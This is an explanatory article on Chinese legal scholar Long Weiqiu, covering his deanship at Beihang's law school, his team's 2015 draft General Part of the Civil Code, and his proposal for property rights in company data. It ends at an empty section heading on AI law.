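# Long Weiqiu: from civil law to the law of data and artificial intelligence

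## Legal education, early scholarship and posts at Beihang University

Long Weiqiu (龙卫球) is a Chinese legal scholar at Beihang University, an engineering university in Beijing that specialises in aeronautics and space. He started out in civil law and from about 2015 also wrote about property rights in the data that companies hold. In 2019 he began writing about how China should legislate for artificial intelligence. He was dean of Beihang's law school for at least sixteen years.

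Civil law and AI are closely connected, because civil law settles what a person can own and who pays when something causes harm, and new technology reopens both questions. Long's job probably also encouraged the move to AI. Beihang's law school needed a purpose within a university of engineers, so it worked on the law of space, aviation, radio and later the internet, often for the ministries in charge of them.

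### Civil law and its General Part

Civil law governs dealings between private individuals or companies, including contracts, ownership, compensation for harm, marriage and inheritance. Other branches of law cover crime and the powers of the state. Countries in the continental European tradition put most of their civil law into a single code. The German code, in force since 1900, has five books: a General Part, obligations (mainly contracts and compensation), property, family and succession. The General Part contains the rules that the other four books would otherwise have to repeat.

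Suppose an uncle sells a flat that belongs to his sixteen-year-old niece. The rules on sales are in the book on obligations, and the rules on when the buyer becomes the owner are in the book on property. The General Part covers whether a sixteen-year-old can legally bind herself, whether the uncle had authority to act in her name, whether she can undo the deal if the buyer lied, and how long she has to sue. A lawyer would look there for the same issues if the uncle had let the flat or borrowed money against it.

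Yang Lixin, a professor at Renmin University, gives a Chinese version of the list in *民法总则编的框架结构及应当规定的主要问题* (杨, 2015). He proposed a General Part with nine chapters: general rules, natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated bodies, objects of rights, civil rights and duties, legal acts, agency, civil liability, and time limits. A legal act is a declaration made to change a legal position, such as accepting an offer or writing a will. The chapter on objects of rights bears most directly on Long's later work because it deals with what a right can attach to, a question that is harder to answer for a database than for land or a car.

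China adopted this layout early. As Liang Huixing (梁) recounts in *關於中國民法典編纂*, the last imperial government finished a draft civil code at the end of 1910, with 1,569 articles in the five German books. The revolution of 1911 ended the dynasty before the draft could become law. In 1925 the republic reworked it into a second draft of 1,745 articles, borrowing somewhat from the Swiss law of obligations, but this also failed to become law. Liang credits the first draft with bringing German legal concepts into China and deeply influencing Chinese legislation and theory ever since.

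Xu Guodong (徐, 2000) opposed keeping the German scheme in *民法典草案的基本结构*, arguing that the General Part hides the value of the law of persons. His objection is understandable, since a list like Yang's makes the human being one heading among nine, next to agency and time limits. Xu, a professor at Xiamen University, returned to an older Roman arrangement of persons, things and actions, which he traced to Cicero, and proposed a code with two main parts, on personal relations and property relations. But within those parts he followed the newer Dutch and Russian codes, which themselves develop the German model.

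The German layout saves repetition and gives courts one idea of a valid legal act to use across sales, leases and wills. But it is abstract, and a reader with a simple problem has to put the answer together from two or three books of the code. The Chinese legislature accepted this drawback in 2017, when it passed the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which later became the first book of the Civil Code.

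Long's textbook 《民法总论》 (General Theory of Civil Law) covers this General Part, which is the most abstract part of the code and, as Xu's objection shows, is disputed. Xu wrote that in most countries scholars supply the drafts of a civil code, and that several drafts usually come before the final one. Xu had the idea of writing a draft in 1997, and the Ministry of Justice backed the project a year later. Long also later led a scholars' draft, a proposed text without legal force that academics offer to the legislature.

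### Education and early career

Little is recorded about Long's early years. The only evidence of where Long studied comes from Nanchang University, in the southern province of Jiangxi, where Long gave a guest lecture on property rights in data on 6 May 2024. The law school's notice of the lecture, *北京航空航天大学教授、知名校友龙卫球莅临南昌大学法学院开展“数据财产权化合理基础与结构原理”学术讲座* by Xiang Yiwei (项), calls Long a well-known alumnus of the school but gives no degree or year.

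Long also spent time in the United States, or at least received a grant to do so. When he lectured in Helsinki in November 2017 on China's plans for a civil code, the Finnish China Law Center (2017) introduced him as a Fulbright Scholar, the recipient of a US government grant for academic exchange. It did not give the year or the host university. Long's later degrees, teachers, first teaching post and year of arrival at Beihang are unknown.

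### Dean at Beihang

The earliest sign that Long was dean is a headline of 25 December 2007 on the news page (*新闻动态*) of Beihang's law school (北航法学院), which reported that Dean Long had attended a seminar on space technology, policy and law. Eight days earlier, the school had called him "Professor Long" in a headline about a talk on the Property Law, which had come into force that October. The difference in title hardly proves that he took office in between. The headlines are more useful for showing the range of the job, which included both property law and space policy.

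Long was still dean in 2012 and in 2017, and Nanchang gave him the title in May 2024. According to Xiang, Long also headed Beihang's Institute for Advanced Studies in Humanities and Social Sciences and received the special allowance that the State Council, China's central government, pays to selected experts. It is unclear when he took over the institute. The law school was working with the institute by November 2012, when the school's news page reported that the two had held an international conference on Roman public law.

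By the summer of 2025 the law school had a new dean, Pan Weijiang (泮伟江). A headline of 15 August on the 北航法学院 news page describes him as dean and reports his trip to Europe with colleagues, and in September he gave the dean's speech to the new students. If Nanchang's introduction of Long was up to date, the post changed hands between May 2024 and August 2025. Pan came from inside the school, having studied law at Tsinghua University and joined Beihang in July 2009, according to Beihang University's staff profile *pan weijiang*. An undated Beihang University staff list places Pan under legal theory and Long under civil and commercial law.

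Beihang University's School of Law, which Long led, was established only in 2002. It traces its roots to a politics teaching department of 1952. Law teaching got its own section in 1987, when a patent research institute was also set up, and a law department in 1997. The school could offer master's degrees from 2005.

Under Long, Beihang's law school (北航法学院) gained the right to train doctoral students in every branch of law, from civil law to criminal procedure. The school announced on its news page on 16 March 2011 that the State Council's degrees committee had approved law at Beihang as a "first-level" doctoral discipline. Beihang was the thirteenth institution in the country to receive this status. In 2017 the Ministry of Education ranked the school fifteenth among Chinese law schools, a high place for one that had been a department twenty years earlier. Long is not mentioned in Beihang's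 own history of the school, so it is unclear how much he contributed to its rise.

### Law among the engineers

Beihang's law school built its reputation on the legal problems of the university's engineers. The university lists more than twenty research institutes and centres at the school. The list below gives those most closely related to technology and lawmaking.

| Year | Body at the law school | State partner |
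|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Institute of Outer Space Law | |
| 2007 | Institute of Aviation Law | |
| 2010 | Spectrum Law and Standards Research Institute | |
| 2011 | National Air Traffic Management Regulations and Standards Center | Air traffic control office of the State Council and the Central Military Commission |
| 2014 | Center for Cyber and Information Law Research | |
| 2015 | Key laboratory for the strategy and law of industrial and information technology | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
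| 2018 | International Cyberspace Governance Research Base | Cyberspace Administration of China; Ministry of Education |
| 2019 | Research Center for the Record and Review System | Legislative Affairs Commission of the National People's Congress |
| 2021 | Institute of Law for Digital Development | |

The space law institute predates the earliest record of Long as dean by seven years, and the patent institute is older still, so the school's interest in technology preceded his deanship. The school first focused on satellites and aircraft, then on radio frequencies, and from 2014 on networks and data, which is roughly when Long's own writing turned to the same subjects. The timing doesn't prove that one shift caused the other, but they were presumably connected in Long's mind, since he approved a cyber law centre and published on data soon afterwards.

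Radio regulation is one example of the school's work with ministries. Phones, broadcasters, aircraft and satellites share the radio spectrum, so someone must decide who may transmit on which frequencies. The school opened its spectrum institute in 2010, and in March 2011 one of its lecturers, Xia Chunli, went to Geneva for a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates frequencies between countries. On 21 June 2012 the school's news page reported that China's national radio office had commissioned the school to support preparatory research for a Radio Law. Four years later the National Radio Administration approved a team at the school for radio law and management.

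On the same day in June 2012 the school reported that Long had given a lecture on "administration according to law" to officials of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms and much of the technology industry. Under this principle, officials may act only within the powers that the law gives them. The topic belongs to public law, rather than the law of contracts and property, and the lecture introduced Long to people who write and apply China's technology rules. Three years later the same ministry approved the key laboratory in the table. Beihang calls it the ministry's first and only key laboratory in the humanities.

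The school also finished a research project for the State Oceanic Administration in March 2011, and its air traffic centre ran a training course for military and civilian air traffic bodies in November 2012.

Of the technical subjects, Long's personal involvement is clearest in space law. The university also houses a regional centre for space science and technology education (RCSSTEAP), which teaches students from Asia and the Pacific. An undated RCSSTEAP faculty page, *Long Weiqiu*, places him in the centre's space law and policy group and gives his research interests as civil and commercial law and space law. It lists no courses or publications, so it is better evidence that he had a role there than that he produced much work in the field.

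### Offices and invitations

Beihang University says its law school holds several offices in China's law societies, the national bodies that organise research in each branch of law. By its account, the school chairs the science and technology law association of the China Law Society and has vice chairs in the associations for cyber and information law, insurance law, environmental law and behavioural law. It also supplies the secretary-general of the insurance law association and is one of that association's founding institutions. The university doesn't name the office holders or give dates, so it is unclear which of these posts Long held, if any. As a long-serving dean, he would be a likely holder of some of them, but this is a guess.

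In March 2011, the news page of Beihang's law school (北航法学院) carried a speech by Long on a new stage in insurance law research and practice, given at an event of the China Law Society's insurance law body. In December 2012, it reported that he had attended a conference on the history of modern legal education as dean. Neither item's headline identifies him as an officer of the organisation concerned.

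An invitation to a meeting on national legislation mattered more than these. In January 2008 the 北航法学院 news page reported that Long had attended a meeting of experts on the five-year legislative plan of the next National People's Congress, which sets out the laws that China's legislature intends to take up during its term. He therefore had a route to the lawmakers within weeks of his first appearance as dean, more than seven years before his work on the Civil Code. The page does not record what he told them.

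Nearly ten years later, on 26 December 2017, the law school posted two pieces by Long on its website. *《民法总则》的立法意义和创新* was about the significance and innovations of the General Provisions of the Civil Law, and *数据新型财产权构建及其体系研究* was about building a new kind of property right in data.

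## Work on China's Civil Code, 2015 to 2020

The first of those two pieces dealt with a statute for which a team led by Long had published its own draft, a proposed General Part for the Civil Code, in October 2015. Several other groups of scholars also published drafts that year, and the legislature's staff already had their own text.

### How the code was made

The People's Republic had tried to write a civil code four times, in 1954, 1962, 1979 and 2001. The official explanation of the final draft, printed in Chongqing Daily (2020), describes the first two attempts as fruitless. In 1979 economic reform had just begun, so the leadership decided to pass separate statutes as each became ready. The fourth attempt produced a full draft, but the legislature discussed it only once, in December 2002, and then went back to separate statutes.

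This left judges with several laws that could apply to the same case. Wang Liming, a civil law professor who helped run the China Law Society's work on the code, gave Beijing Youth Daily (2017) the example of a water heater bought online that injures someone through an electrical fault. A judge had to choose among the statutes on contracts, torts, consumer protection and product quality, as well as court interpretations and regulations. Some of the statutes also conflicted, for instance on whether fraud makes a contract void or only lets the victim cancel it.

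The Communist Party's Central Committee called for a civil code in October 2014. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) notes that the party listed the code among the legal institutions that a market needs. In March 2015 the Legislative Affairs Commission, which drafts laws for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, set up a coordinating group with five other bodies: the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office, the State Council's legal office, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Law Society. The plan was for the General Part to come first and the other books afterwards. According to Shen Chunyao (沈, 2018), who headed the Commission, Xi Jinping chaired the meeting that approved the approach in principle in June 2016.

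The Standing Committee considered the draft General Provisions three times in 2016, and the public sent in 70,227 comments. The full congress passed the statute, which has 206 articles in eleven chapters, on 15 March 2017, and it took effect on 1 October. In August 2018 the Standing Committee received the other six books, on property, contracts, personality rights (such as privacy and reputation), marriage and family, inheritance, and torts. It combined them with the 2017 statute in December 2019. The congress adopted the whole code on 28 May 2020 by 2,879 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, as Xinhua (2020) reported. By then the public had sent in close to 900,000 comments, according to NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session A Guide to China's Civil Code* (2020).

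### The place of scholars' drafts

In *我国民法总则制定中的四个问题*, Xu Guodong (徐, 2017) counted ten drafts of the General Part between the party's decision and November 2016, treating the two versions of the Commission's internal draft as one.

| Date | Who drafted it | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2015 | China Law Society | 219 |
| 23 April 2015 | Liang Huixing's team | 198 |
| 30 April 2015 | Yang Lixin's team | 195 |
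| 28 August 2015 | Legislative Affairs Commission, internal draft | 160, plus an annex of 23 |
| 12 October 2015 | Long Weiqiu's team | 222 |
| 1 December 2015 | Zhang Ziyang, a practising lawyer | 218 |
| February 2016 | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, under Sun Xianzhong | 282 |
| 28 May 2016 | China University of Political Science and Law | 209 |
| 5 July 2016 | Official draft, first reading | 186 |
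| 18 November 2016 | Official draft, second reading | 202 |

The China Law Society's draft had an advantage over Long's. The society belonged to the coordinating group, and its draft drew 2,381 comments from 413 people and 15 organisations. On 24 June 2015 the society formally submitted the text to the Commission's civil law office. The Commission then attached the society's chapter on the objects of rights to its own internal draft. Beihang was not in the group, and Long's draft came out six weeks after the Commission had finished that internal draft, though officials may still have read Long's.

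Lawmakers had relied on professors before. Zhang Hongtao (张洪涛), a law professor at Southeast University, studied the older full-code drafts by Liang and Wang and blamed their weaknesses on a lack of money. In Zhang's account, legislators with little to spend commissioned scholars they already knew well, who recruited people close to them. The drafters then relied on Western codes, which are cheap to look up, and did too little of the costly research into how Chinese people live. Zhang's study does not cover Long's draft, though a university team would probably have faced the same temptation.

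Agreement among the professors did not ensure that the legislature would adopt a proposal. Yang observed that Liang, Wang, Xu and he had all included rules on the objects of rights, and he considered the question settled among scholars, but the legislature passed the General Provisions without a chapter on the subject. Yang also wanted to divide legal persons in the German way, into associations of members and foundations built on a fund. The Commission's first internal draft followed this division, but by November 2015 its staff had replaced it with one between for-profit and non-profit bodies, and the official draft of 2016 kept the change.

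### Long's draft General Part

At 222 articles, Long's draft is the second longest on Xu's list. In its title, 《中华人民共和国民法典·通则编》, Long's team called the General Part 通则, "common rules", while Yang and most of the other drafters used 总则, "general provisions". China's 1986 civil statute, the General Principles of Civil Law, also has 通则 in its name. Yang explains that the lawmakers of 1986 preferred this word because their statute also covered torts, liability for breach of contract and personality rights, which go beyond a General Part. Long may have had a similarly broad book in mind, but the draft's chapter structure is unknown, as is whether it had any rule on data or information.

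Two of its choices are on record. The first concerns the article that defines what civil law covers. The 1986 statute put property relations before personal relations. Xu (徐, 2016), in *将“人前物后”进行到底*, found that Long, Liang, Yang and the China Law Society had all reversed this order. The legislature did too. Article 2 of the Civil Code, as printed in Chongqing Daily, refers to "personal relations and property relations" among equal parties.

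The second choice was to call human beings "natural persons" rather than "citizens". Xu counted 52 uses of "citizen" and two of "natural person" in the 1986 statute. The official draft of July 2016 had no uses of "citizen" and 22 of "natural person". Every draft Xu had seen by then, including Long's, made the same change, and so did the enacted code.

Xu disliked using "natural person" as the general term. He argued that what people can do in civil law often depends on their status. Serving soldiers may not run businesses, for example, and foreigners face limits on buying homes and taking jobs. He would have kept "citizen" for ordinary use and "natural person" for cases involving foreigners. But foreigners also rent flats and sign contracts in China, so a code that used only "citizen" would need separate wording for them. Xu had a better case on the history of the term. Long had written in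 the 2001 edition of his textbook that the German code of 1900 was the first to use "natural person". Xu pointed to the Louisiana code of 1825, which had already contrasted natural persons with corporations.

The rival drafts differed more on what a right can attach to. The China Law Society listed physical things first, then securities such as cheques and shares. It put personal interests in a final group of "other" objects, with intellectual products, online virtual property and businesses. Yang put personal interests first. He proposed treating online property as a thing, divided into virtual land and virtual movables, so that the ordinary rules of ownership would apply to it. He also separated personal information from business information, and wanted the law to protect business information as a property interest. So by the spring of 2015, a rival's proposal contained a rule close to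 the one Long later sought for company data.

### Xu's criticism

Xu had argued since 2001 that personal relations should come first in a civil code, because a person has to exist before owning anything. Colleagues replied that things exist for the sake of people, so a code that starts with property is still humane. They later adopted Xu's order, but in his 2016 article he complained that they had changed only the definition. He thought the new order called for rebuilding the whole system.

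His detailed examples all come from the Commission's internal draft of August 2015 and the China Law Society chapter attached to it. Several concern the order of items in lists. The lists of objects, rights and remedies all began with property, and an apology was the last of ten remedies. Two other examples matter more in practice. The internal draft made fairness a principle for all of civil law, although Xu thought it suited exchange and compensation, and a parent who supports a child is not making an exchange. The draft also treated every void act as void from the beginning. That works for a sale, where the buyer returns the goods and the seller returns the money. But when a court annuls a marriage, the couple's children are still their children, and the Marriage Law of the time let the court divide what the couple had acquired together.

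Xu applied the general charge to Long's draft by name but took no example from it. The charge is too broad for at least one of the four drafts he named, since Yang had put personal interests first among the objects of rights and personal rights first among the kinds of rights. Xu himself praised Sun Xianzhong for writing separate rules for personal and property acts. Whether the criticism fits Long's draft cannot be judged, because the content of his lists, fairness clause and rules on void acts is unknown. The criticism fits the enacted code better, since Article 6 keeps fairness as a general principle and the books on property and contracts come before those on personality rights and the family.

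### Consultations

The Commission held meetings on the outline of the General Part on 28 January and 31 March 2015. From 14 to 16 September it brought 19 civil law professors to Beijing to review the internal draft article by article. Xu, who was one of them, recalled that most of the professors accepted placing persons before property. In March 2016 the Commission sent a revised version to civil law teachers at universities, and that autumn the Standing Committee held four meetings in different parts of the country. It is unknown which of these consultations, if any, Long joined.

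On 15 November 2015, a month after Long's draft appeared, a forum of civil and commercial lawyers from both sides of the Taiwan Strait was held at his university, Beihang. Xu told the forum that the idea of a General Part was foolish, and Chen Ziqiang of National Taiwan University agreed. Xu later decided to tolerate a General Part because he wanted a code and this was the first step towards one.

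It is hard to credit Long with either of the two provisions known from his draft, because both had appeared elsewhere before he published. Three other teams had put persons before property by April 2015, and the professors in Beijing had mostly accepted this order in September. The Commission's staff were already writing "natural person" in August. If Long influenced the statute, he did so on other points or through conversations that left no public record.

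### Long on the new statute

Long gave his Helsinki lecture on 29 November 2017, eight weeks after the General Provisions took effect. According to the Finnish China Law Center, he covered the reasons and conditions for the code, the disputes over its framework, its relationship to existing civil law, and what might come next.

These questions were unsettled at the time. Wang had said in March that scholars still disagreed on whether personality rights should have their own book and whether the code needed a general book on obligations. The official outline reported that month listed books on contracts, property, torts, family and inheritance but none on personality rights, which the legislature later added. The 1986 statute also stayed in force beside the new one, and Shi Hong of the Commission explained that the newer statute would prevail where the two conflicted. The Finnish centre's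 account lists Long's topics but not his positions, so it is unclear where he stood in these disputes.

The title of his December piece on the statute's significance and innovations suggests that he approved of it. His reasons and his later writing on the finished code are unknown.

### What Article 127 decides about data

The legislature nearly made data a form of intellectual property. According to USITO's *NPC Releases Updated Civil Law*, Article 108 of the draft released in July 2016 listed "data information" among the objects of intellectual property, alongside works, patents and trademarks. Many scholars objected. Yang Zhen, a deputy to the congress, told 浙江在线 (2016) that intellectual property protects original work, whereas data excludes originality. A log of taxi journeys, for example, is valuable because it records real journeys.

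Online virtual property raised a different problem. The same report describes a player who lost the contents of a seven-year-old game account with 32 characters, after spending 27,000 yuan on it in three months. If the law treats in-game equipment as property, the player can demand it back, but if the equipment is just part of a service contract with the game company, the player can claim only compensation. Xue Jun of Peking University thought that the answer should depend on what people value, and that a player who wants the equipment itself should have a property claim.

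The legislature avoided both questions. It removed data from the list of intellectual property and wrote Article 127, which leaves the protection of data and online virtual property to other laws. The Civil Code kept the article unchanged. An expert told 新民周刊 (2020) that the drafters used vague wording on especially contentious issues, such as virtual property and big data.

Article 127 establishes that civil law can protect data and that data is not simply another kind of intellectual property. It adds little else, because Article 11 of the code already gives precedence to special rules in other laws. The code does not establish whether anyone can own data, whether the right would belong to the company that collected it or the people it describes, or what the holder could demand from someone who copies it. A company whose database a rival has copied cannot win on Article 127 alone and needs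 a claim under another law, such as the law on unfair competition. Long proposed new property rights in data to give such a company a claim of its own.

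## Property rights in company data, from 2015

Long first proposed new property rights in data in October 2015, the month his team published its draft General Part. He presented the idea at a civil law conference at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, and an early version came out in a conference volume in 2016. The developed article followed in 政法论坛 (Tribune of Political Science and Law) in 2017. Long's *再论企业数据保护的财产权化路径*, published in 东方法学 (Oriental Law) in 2018, restates the theory and then qualifies it heavily.

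Long's theory starts from the investment companies make in the equipment, staff and methods that turn scattered information into a usable set of data. He thinks they will invest less if anyone can take the result. He cites John Locke's view that people acquire property in a thing by working on it. He also thinks that lawmakers in Europe and China gave individuals rights over their personal information but gave none to the companies that process it. In his view, companies responded by evading the rules, for example by treating silence as consent, which harmed individuals as well.

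### What existing law could not do

A contract binds only the people who made it. A company can make its software supplier promise to keep data confidential, but that promise doesn't bind a thief who breaks into the server. Long Weiqiu considered this a basic defect, because outsiders often do the damage.

Intellectual property law can be enforced against outsiders, but it protects only certain kinds of material. Wang Liming's *数据何以确权* (王利明, 2023) explains this limit in more detail than Long does. Copyright requires originality, as critics of the draft General Provisions had already pointed out. Trade secret law requires secrecy, so it doesn't cover customer reviews that a platform shows to everyone.

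The remaining option was the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, whose Article 2 is a general clause that courts can apply to unfair conduct the statute doesn't list. Long saw a trend from 2017 towards using the clause to protect data, sometimes simply because a company had spent money on it. A Shanghai court protected steel prices that a company had gathered with much labour and expense. A Beijing court ruled against Maimai, a networking app that had taken the job and education details of people on the social media platform Weibo without its permission or theirs. Long thought such judgments came close to recognising a new property right under another name. But the trend was older than he suggested, since the steel case dates from 2012 and he also cites a 1997 case about a financial database.

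Long used two disputes from 2017 to show what happens when companies have no clear claim to data. In one, the courier company SF Express announced on 1 June that it was cutting off data to Cainiao, a logistics company linked to Alibaba. Both companies said they were protecting users, while commentators saw a fight for control of logistics data. The State Post Bureau intervened and the dispute died down.

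The other dispute concerned Huawei's Honor Magic phone, which read users' WeChat conversations to offer them addresses, weather and other information. Tencent, which owns WeChat, accused Huawei of taking its data and invading users' privacy. Huawei replied that the data belonged to the users, who had agreed. Tencent took the matter to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in August, but the ministry did little more than urge companies to manage user information properly.

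Long concluded that even very large companies had to settle privately or ask a regulator for help. The disputes support that conclusion better than they support his remedy, a new property right. Tencent and Huawei disagreed about whose data it was, and such a right would have helped only if it came with a rule for deciding that.

### The two rights

Long divides the life of data into two stages. In the first, individuals have personality rights and property rights in the initial data about them. In the second, companies receive a data operation right and a data asset right.

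The data operation right is a legal qualification to collect, process, use and trade data. Companies in ordinary fields would have it automatically, but those handling financial, medical, judicial or telecoms data would need a licence. Every holder would have to collect data lawfully. For personal information, holders would also need a lawful purpose and the person's consent, and would have to limit the data to what is necessary, store it only briefly and remove identifying details.

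The data asset right is property in the narrow sense. It covers a set of data that a company has lawfully obtained and processed. The company may possess, use, earn money from and dispose of the set, and may exclude everyone else from it. Long suggested that the right last around fifteen years.

Even so, the company's control is incomplete. The people the data describes can withdraw consent, correct their entries or have them deleted. The company may use the data only for the purpose it gave them, and it needs their consent and a security assessment before passing the data to anyone else.

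The European Union's database right of 1996, which Long treated as a limited first attempt at the same thing, also lasts fifteen years. It protects a maker who has invested substantially in a database, even an unoriginal one. But in a case about British horse racing data, the European Court of Justice counted only investment in gathering and checking existing data, not in creating new data. Long saw this as one reason the right suited big data poorly, since many companies create data simply by doing business.

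### A shop's customer records

Suppose an online shop compiles its customers' purchase records, and a stranger copies the whole set and sells it. Leaving criminal law aside, the claims would look like this:

| Basis of the claim | The shop | The customers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | No claim against the stranger, only against someone who broke a promise to the shop | A claim against the shop if it broke its own terms |
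| Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law | A claim if the stranger is a competing business and the court finds the copying unfair | No claim, because the clause deals with disputes between businesses |
| Long's scheme | A claim against anyone who copies or uses the set without permission | Rights in the data about them, against both the shop and the stranger |

The customers could also rely on personal information law in all three situations. For the shop, the difference is greatest when the stranger is not a rival. If the stranger is a private individual or a business in a different trade, a claim under Article 2 may fail, but the data asset right would still apply because it attaches to the data and doesn't depend on competition between them.

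The shop's right would have limits. The shop would have to delete the records of a customer's purchases if she asked. If a forecasting company lawfully bought the records and produced a valuable new data set from them, that company would own the new set, and the shop could claim only a reasonable price for its contribution.

For online retail, Long proposed a high threshold for the data operation right, so that it would mostly go to large companies with the money and skill to protect data. Smaller retailers would buy access to data technology at a reasonable price. Long doesn't explain who would then own the smaller retailers' records. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his warning, in the same article, that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent collect huge amounts of data and share little.

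### A private right with public limits

By 2018 Long was arguing that company data could become property but not purely property, because the same data serves several purposes at once. A company may sell traffic data as a product while the city needs the same data to manage its roads. Data also affects competition, public access to information, personal privacy and national security. Ordinary ownership starts from the owner's freedom to decide, and Long thought this was the wrong model for something in which so many others have an interest.

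He therefore made the company's private interest the core of the right, but restricted it. Competition law would stop companies from using the right to build monopolies. A company whose data revealed something about an epidemic, a natural disaster or a terrorist attack would have to tell the authorities promptly, and security would always take priority over profit. Researchers could use data for non-profit work if they paid a reasonable price, a less generous rule than the copyright exceptions that inspired it.

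Long compared the data asset right with trademark law, which gives a company a private right partly so that consumers can tell products apart. On this view, the data asset right is meant to encourage a data economy that benefits everyone, with company profit as the incentive.

The restrictions address much of the worry about giving companies too much power, but they weaken one of the best arguments for property, which is that it reduces uncertainty. A buyer of land can usually find out what the seller owns, while a buyer of data under Long's scheme would have to check consents, purposes, security duties and possible public claims, and so would face nearly as much uncertainty as the new right was supposed to remove.

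### Rules on conduct instead of property

Long's articles are on one side of a large debate. Liu Wenjie (刘文杰, 2023), in *数据产权的法律表达*, lists both among the property theories and contrasts these with the views that unfair competition law or contract law should govern company data. Some writers adopted Long's scheme directly. For instance, *数据新型财产权的构建路径研究* (2020) gives network operators the same two rights.

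Yu Baihua (于柏华) rejects the whole approach in *企业数据财产属性的区分判定* (2024). Yu argues that private property must be a separate thing, come from labour and do more good under exclusive control than in common use, and that most company data does not meet these conditions. Personal data cannot be separated from the person, and other facts are more useful if everyone is free to use them. Yu makes an exception for data that is itself an intellectual creation. For the rest, Yu says competition law should protect the company's competitive advantage without making the data its property.

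Wang replies that courts cannot tell unfair free-riding from fair use until they know whether the company has an interest worth protecting. The general clauses also give judges wide discretion. Competition law can punish those who copy data, but it cannot provide rules for licensing data, transferring it or using it as security for a loan.

The last of these replies is the strongest. The free-riding argument is weaker, because a law can forbid certain methods, such as deceiving a company or breaking through its security, without deciding that the data is property. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, now does this. Article 13 bars businesses from obtaining or using a competitor's lawfully held data by such means where this harms the competitor and disrupts the market. The shop in the example therefore has a clearer claim against a rival, but still no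 general right that it could enforce against everyone.

### Reuse and the many contributors

In *财产制度的演化与博弈*, Ran Gaoran (冉高苒, 2026) argues that an exclusive right suits data poorly because many people can use the same data at once without using it up. If every later user has to pay the first holder, new products become more expensive and fewer people make them. Ran also doubts the argument that investment justifies such a right, since much data is a by-product of other activities. A shop would record its sales even without a property right, because it needs the records to deliver goods and collect payment. Long's argument from investment is stronger for the cost of cleaning and organising the records afterwards.

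Wang expects the opposite effect on reuse. Companies without legal protection rely on technical barriers and keep data to themselves, whereas a company with a secure right can safely license it. Contracts would also become shorter, because the parties would no longer have to specify in detail who may do what. Both predictions are plausible, but they rest on theory. The effect on reuse probably depends on how readily companies license data once they have the right, and a company that profits from keeping rivals out has little reason to license its data.

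The number of contributors causes a further difficulty. The restaurant review platform Dianping depends on the diners who write reviews, the restaurants that supply information and the company that runs the site. If all of them owned the whole data set, nobody could use it without everyone else's permission.

Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (熊丙万 and 何娟, 2023) reply in *数据确权* that each individual's data is worth little by itself, and that if people deserve compensation for it, the state can provide this through taxes without dividing up the property. They add that a company's property right would still have to respect existing rights in personal information.

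Wang divides the rights into two tiers. The sources of the data, such as diners and restaurants, keep their existing rights in personal information, copyright and trade secrets, and these rights take priority. The processor, in this case Dianping, gets property in the collection as a whole. It may hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, and can demand that others stop interfering. A large shop that processes its own data on a platform can be both a source and a processor.

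Wang's approach is close to Long's division between individuals and companies, but Long gives individuals property rights in their initial data. Wang denies users a property right in non-personal data, arguing that it arises automatically and takes no extra work. That is true of a location log but much less true of a carefully written restaurant review, although copyright may cover the review. Wang also opposes a fixed time limit, whereas Long suggested fifteen years. Cheng (2024), in *On Enterprise Data Rights Theory*, prefers a single new property right for companies, which would avoid separating an operation right from an asset right.

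Ran would start instead with the uses of data. Property law can let an owner exclude everyone else, which is simple and easy to administer, or it can set detailed rules on who may use a resource and for what. Ran follows the American property scholar Henry Smith in calling the second approach governance, and prefers it for data. Ran would replace the single owner with a group of stakeholders, including the sources, holders and users. The shop might then be allowed to analyse the records, while customers could get copies and researchers could study them in anonymous form.

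Ran accepts that such rules cost more to write and enforce, and that processed data products are scarcer than raw data and so closer to traditional property. With all the restrictions that Long added in 2018, the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly over uses that nobody has foreseen. A company could normally refuse such uses under Long's approach, but would have no general right to do so under Ran's.

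### The Data Twenty Articles and the law in 2026

In December 2022 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Data Twenty Articles, a policy document on data. Its two main divisions, as Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, 2023) sets out in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置*, are between public, company and personal data, and between the rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to commercialise data products. The document also promises that the sources of data will have access to what they helped to create, as Shen Weixing (申卫星, 2025) notes in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系*, and that processors will have control over data they lawfully hold.

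The document moved official policy towards Long's position that companies need recognised interests in data. However, its three rights differ from his two. Long's data operation right determines who may enter the data business, while the similarly named right in the policy concerns the marketing of finished products. His data asset right combines the powers to hold, use and profit from data, which the policy separates. It is unknown whether his work influenced the drafters.

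According to Xiang's report of Long's Nanchang lecture in May 2024, Long stressed the policy's importance for research on data property and argued that the rights should vary with the class and grade of the data. He wanted the policy to develop into a structure with different but coordinated rules for company, public and personal data. This continues his 2018 argument that a simple form of ownership would not work. Xiang doesn't record which rights Long would attach to each kind of data, or whether Long still wanted the two company rights in their original form.

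A policy document cannot create property rights by itself. Ning Yuan (宁园) points out in *从数据生产到数据流通* (2023) that the Data Twenty Articles encourage data to circulate but leave open who has the initial legal right to it. Local legislation has been cautious too. Shanghai's 2021 data regulations have a chapter on protecting interests in data, but Wang observes that they avoid the term "data right". In *数据分层确权的法理构造* (2025), Shi Jianzhong (时建中) still blamed unclear property rules for weak incentives to supply and trade data.

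Registration has moved ahead of legislation. In *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建*, Zhang Suhua (张素华, 2025) describes a Chinese pattern of policy first, then practice, then theory. By July 2026, three official systems were running in parallel, according to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property*. The intellectual property office oversees data as intellectual property, the National Data Administration oversees data property rights, and the Ministry of Finance oversees data as an asset. Private Chinese companies made most of the registrations in the pilot schemes, mainly to develop data products for internal use.

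China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, 27.3% more than the year before, according to a national survey cited by Huang, Fan and Song (2026). Companies were responsible for about nine-tenths of the increase. The use of data for training and running AI grew faster, by 42.9%.

But China still had no national statute giving companies the general property right that Long proposed in 2015. According to China IPR, if the shop in the example had registered its records as intellectual property, a court would accept its registration certificate as preliminary evidence. The shop would still have to win its case under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

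## Law for technology and artificial intelligence, from 2019

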